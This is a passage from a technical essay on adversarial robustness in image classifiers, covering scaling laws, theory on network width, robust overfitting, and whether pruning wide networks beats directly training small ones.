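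The fitted law suggested that the record-holding network at the time, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation on more data, beat it by about one percentage point, reaching 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. In this range, direct training finds smaller robust networks if it has more data. Bartoldson and colleagues set a new record of 73.71% with a larger network and more computation.

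The formula also implies that once A/N^α + E exceeds the target loss, no amount of data is enough to reach that target. Prach and Lampert saw diminishing returns of this kind in networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1. At a fixed size, more data eventually stopped helping much, and the gains from longer training on the same data also levelled off. But the formula describes networks that this training method finds, so we cannot use it to determine whether a better network of the same size exists. It is also unreliable for networks as small as those in the pruning experiments.

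Some of the remaining error is unrelated to network size. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three of their team members and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. They judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had erased the object or turned it into another one. Their fitted scaling law levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. They estimate that people would also label about 90% of the 10,000 attacked test images correctly, assuming that people correctly label every image that the network does.

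*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared a broader range of vision models and found that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. However, the tests used random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than attacks that search for the worst alteration.

### Why width helps training converge

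Some theory supports the idea that wide networks are easier to train robustly. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) studied two-layer ReLU networks with inputs of length 1. They assumed that any two of the n training inputs are at least δ apart and that the adversary can move an input by at most ρ, where δ(δ − 2ρ) is at least some γ > 0. Adversarial training from random weights then very probably reaches a robust training loss of at most ε if the width is at least a certain polynomial in the input dimension d and (n/ε)^(1/γ). The number of training steps is polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ). An earlier result by Gao and colleagues needed a width exponential in d.

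The proof has three parts:

1. A very wide network can change its output a lot while each neuron's weights barely move. As long as they stay near their starting values, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, at every possible input at once.
2. For a linear model, the loss on any fixed set of altered inputs is convex in the weights, so gradient descent has no bad valleys to get stuck in. The adversary changes the altered inputs at every step, but a standard result on online learning covers this case. Averaged over the steps, the loss is almost as low as the worst-case loss of the best network near the starting point.
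3. A robust network does exist near the starting point. It approximates Σ yᵢ·q(⟨xᵢ, x⟩), where q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when x is near the training input xᵢ and close to 0 when x is near any other.

The small networks of Ye and colleagues lack the first property, so training them can get stuck. But the theorem requires enormous widths unless the inputs are very far apart. For example, with δ = 0.5, ρ = 0.05, n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, γ is 0.2 and (n/ε)^(1/γ) is about 3 × 10^28. The theorem gives only a sufficient width, so it does not prove that narrow networks fail.

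The robust network in step 3 compares each input with every training example. It fits the training set, but the proof does not show that it is robust on fresh data, and nothing suggests that pruning could make it small. The theorem therefore explains why adversarial training of wide networks succeeds on the training set, but not why pruning those networks afterward can succeed.

### When extra width makes robustness worse

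Width does not always help, even when training finds the best weights. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) analyzed a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer and trained output weights. The labels are a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise. They derived an exact formula for the robust error on fresh data as the number of neurons, the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. Simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions closely matched the formula.

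Without an adversary, the error peaks at N = n and then falls, reaching its minimum as N/n goes to infinity. But in the noiseless case with n three times the dimension, if an adversary can move inputs by a distance r of up to 0.5, the best N is a finite multiple of n, and adding neurons beyond that increases the robust error. When r is 1 or more, the robust error at every width is higher than that of a model that always outputs zero.

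In this model the robust training loss is convex in the trained weights, so every local minimum is global at any width. The result therefore isolates the statistical effect of extra neurons, which is often harmful. Hassani and Javanmard see no contradiction with the law of robustness, because a robust model need not fit the noise. However, their setting is very different from image classification, because the true rule is linear and the first layer is not trained.

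A related problem in deep networks is robust overfitting, in which robust error on fresh data rises as adversarial training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found it on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Stopping training early matched the gains of almost every then-recent improvement to adversarial training. They also found that error can fall again as networks grow, as in ordinary learning, but this did not explain the overfitting.

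In theory, robust overfitting occurs in some settings but not in others. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Fu and Wang proved in 2025 that very long adversarial training makes some wide networks less robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that two-layer transformers can fit their training data robustly and still have low robust error on new data if the perturbations are small enough and the signal is strong enough relative to the noise.

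Robust overfitting makes the pruning experiments harder to interpret, because removing weights may reduce this overfitting. In the HYDRA experiments on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, removing 90% of one network's weights raised its robust accuracy from 60.1% to 62.8%. The larger network could already represent the sparser one, so the gain probably came from less overfitting or from the additional training.

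### A large network on the way to a small one

Training a wide network and then pruning it together form a learner that, when pruning succeeds, outputs a small model. The wide network is only an intermediate step. These experiments therefore do not show that an efficient learner must output a large model. If anything, they are evidence against this for the tasks and sizes tested.

Learning three-term DNF formulas is only loosely like pruning. The learner returns a larger 3-CNF formula and, unless RP = NP, cannot always convert it efficiently into a three-term formula that fits the data. Learning halfspaces from Gaussian inputs is more like pruning, because the learner fits a huge polynomial, uses it to narrow the search, and returns a halfspace.

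The task of Garg and colleagues does not fit, since no efficient method can compress its large model to anywhere near the size of the smallest robust one. Pruning experiments show that image classifiers can shrink a great deal, but not that the pruned networks are close to the smallest possible. After HYDRA removes 99% of VGG-16's weights, about 150,000 remain. If a robust network with 5,000 weights existed and no efficient method could find it, the experiments would give the same results.

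### Other explanations for the advantage of pruning

Weak attacks cannot explain the largest gaps. On MNIST, pruning improved accuracy under attack by 78 points, whereas AutoAttack lowered published results on CIFAR-10 by at most 6.4 points. Weak attacks could matter for the ResNet of Ye and colleagues, where the advantage of pruning was only 3.5 points. That advantage could disappear if PGD overstated the robustness of the pruned network more than that of the directly trained one. Nobody appears to have retested both networks with a stronger attack.

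Pruned networks also receive more computation than small networks trained directly. HYDRA trains for 100 passes, searches for 20 and fine-tunes for another 100, and the first two stages use the full-size network. Ye and colleagues doubled the training time of their small CIFAR-10 networks if the loss was still falling, but this does not match the total computation used for pruning. Longer training would not help a network stuck at a saddle point, although restarts might.

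Regularization plausibly explains the cases where direct training already works and pruning adds a few points. It does not explain the failures at w = 1 on MNIST, where the training loss hardly fell. Those failures suggest an optimization problem, though they depend heavily on the starting weights. For methods that remove individual weights, the choice of connections may also matter, because a thin dense network and a sparse wide one with the same number of weights can represent different functions.

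To separate these explanations, researchers could fix one small architecture and compare direct training with many restarts, filter pruning from a wider network, and distillation. For sparse networks, they could also retrain the selected connections from new random weights. They would give every method the same data and total computation, use held-out images to decide when to stop training, and test the resulting networks with AutoAttack.

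The robust error on the training images would be the most informative measurement. If pruning achieves a low error there and direct training does not, the advantage comes from optimization. If both fit the training images equally well and differ only on new ones, regularization is the more likely explanation. Direct training would only need more compute if the gap closes as it gets more restarts. If a network retrained with only the connections that pruning kept matches the pruned network, the advantage came from the choice of connections.

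A fixed gap in computing time would still not establish the computational view, which concerns how time grows with the size of the problem. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) makes the related point that experiments that fix the amount of computation and test only a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, because more computation for attack or defence could change the results drastically.

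Researchers could measure the growth by labeling inputs with a known small network and keeping only those at which its label provably stays the same throughout U(x). A small robust network would then exist by construction, and they could gradually increase its size. If direct training time grew much faster than the time to train a wider network, that would support the computational view. If pruning could then recover a small network, the larger class would have helped the search. If the wide network was robust but every attempt to shrink it failed, the task would look more like the one that Garg and colleagues constructed, although a better compression method might still exist.
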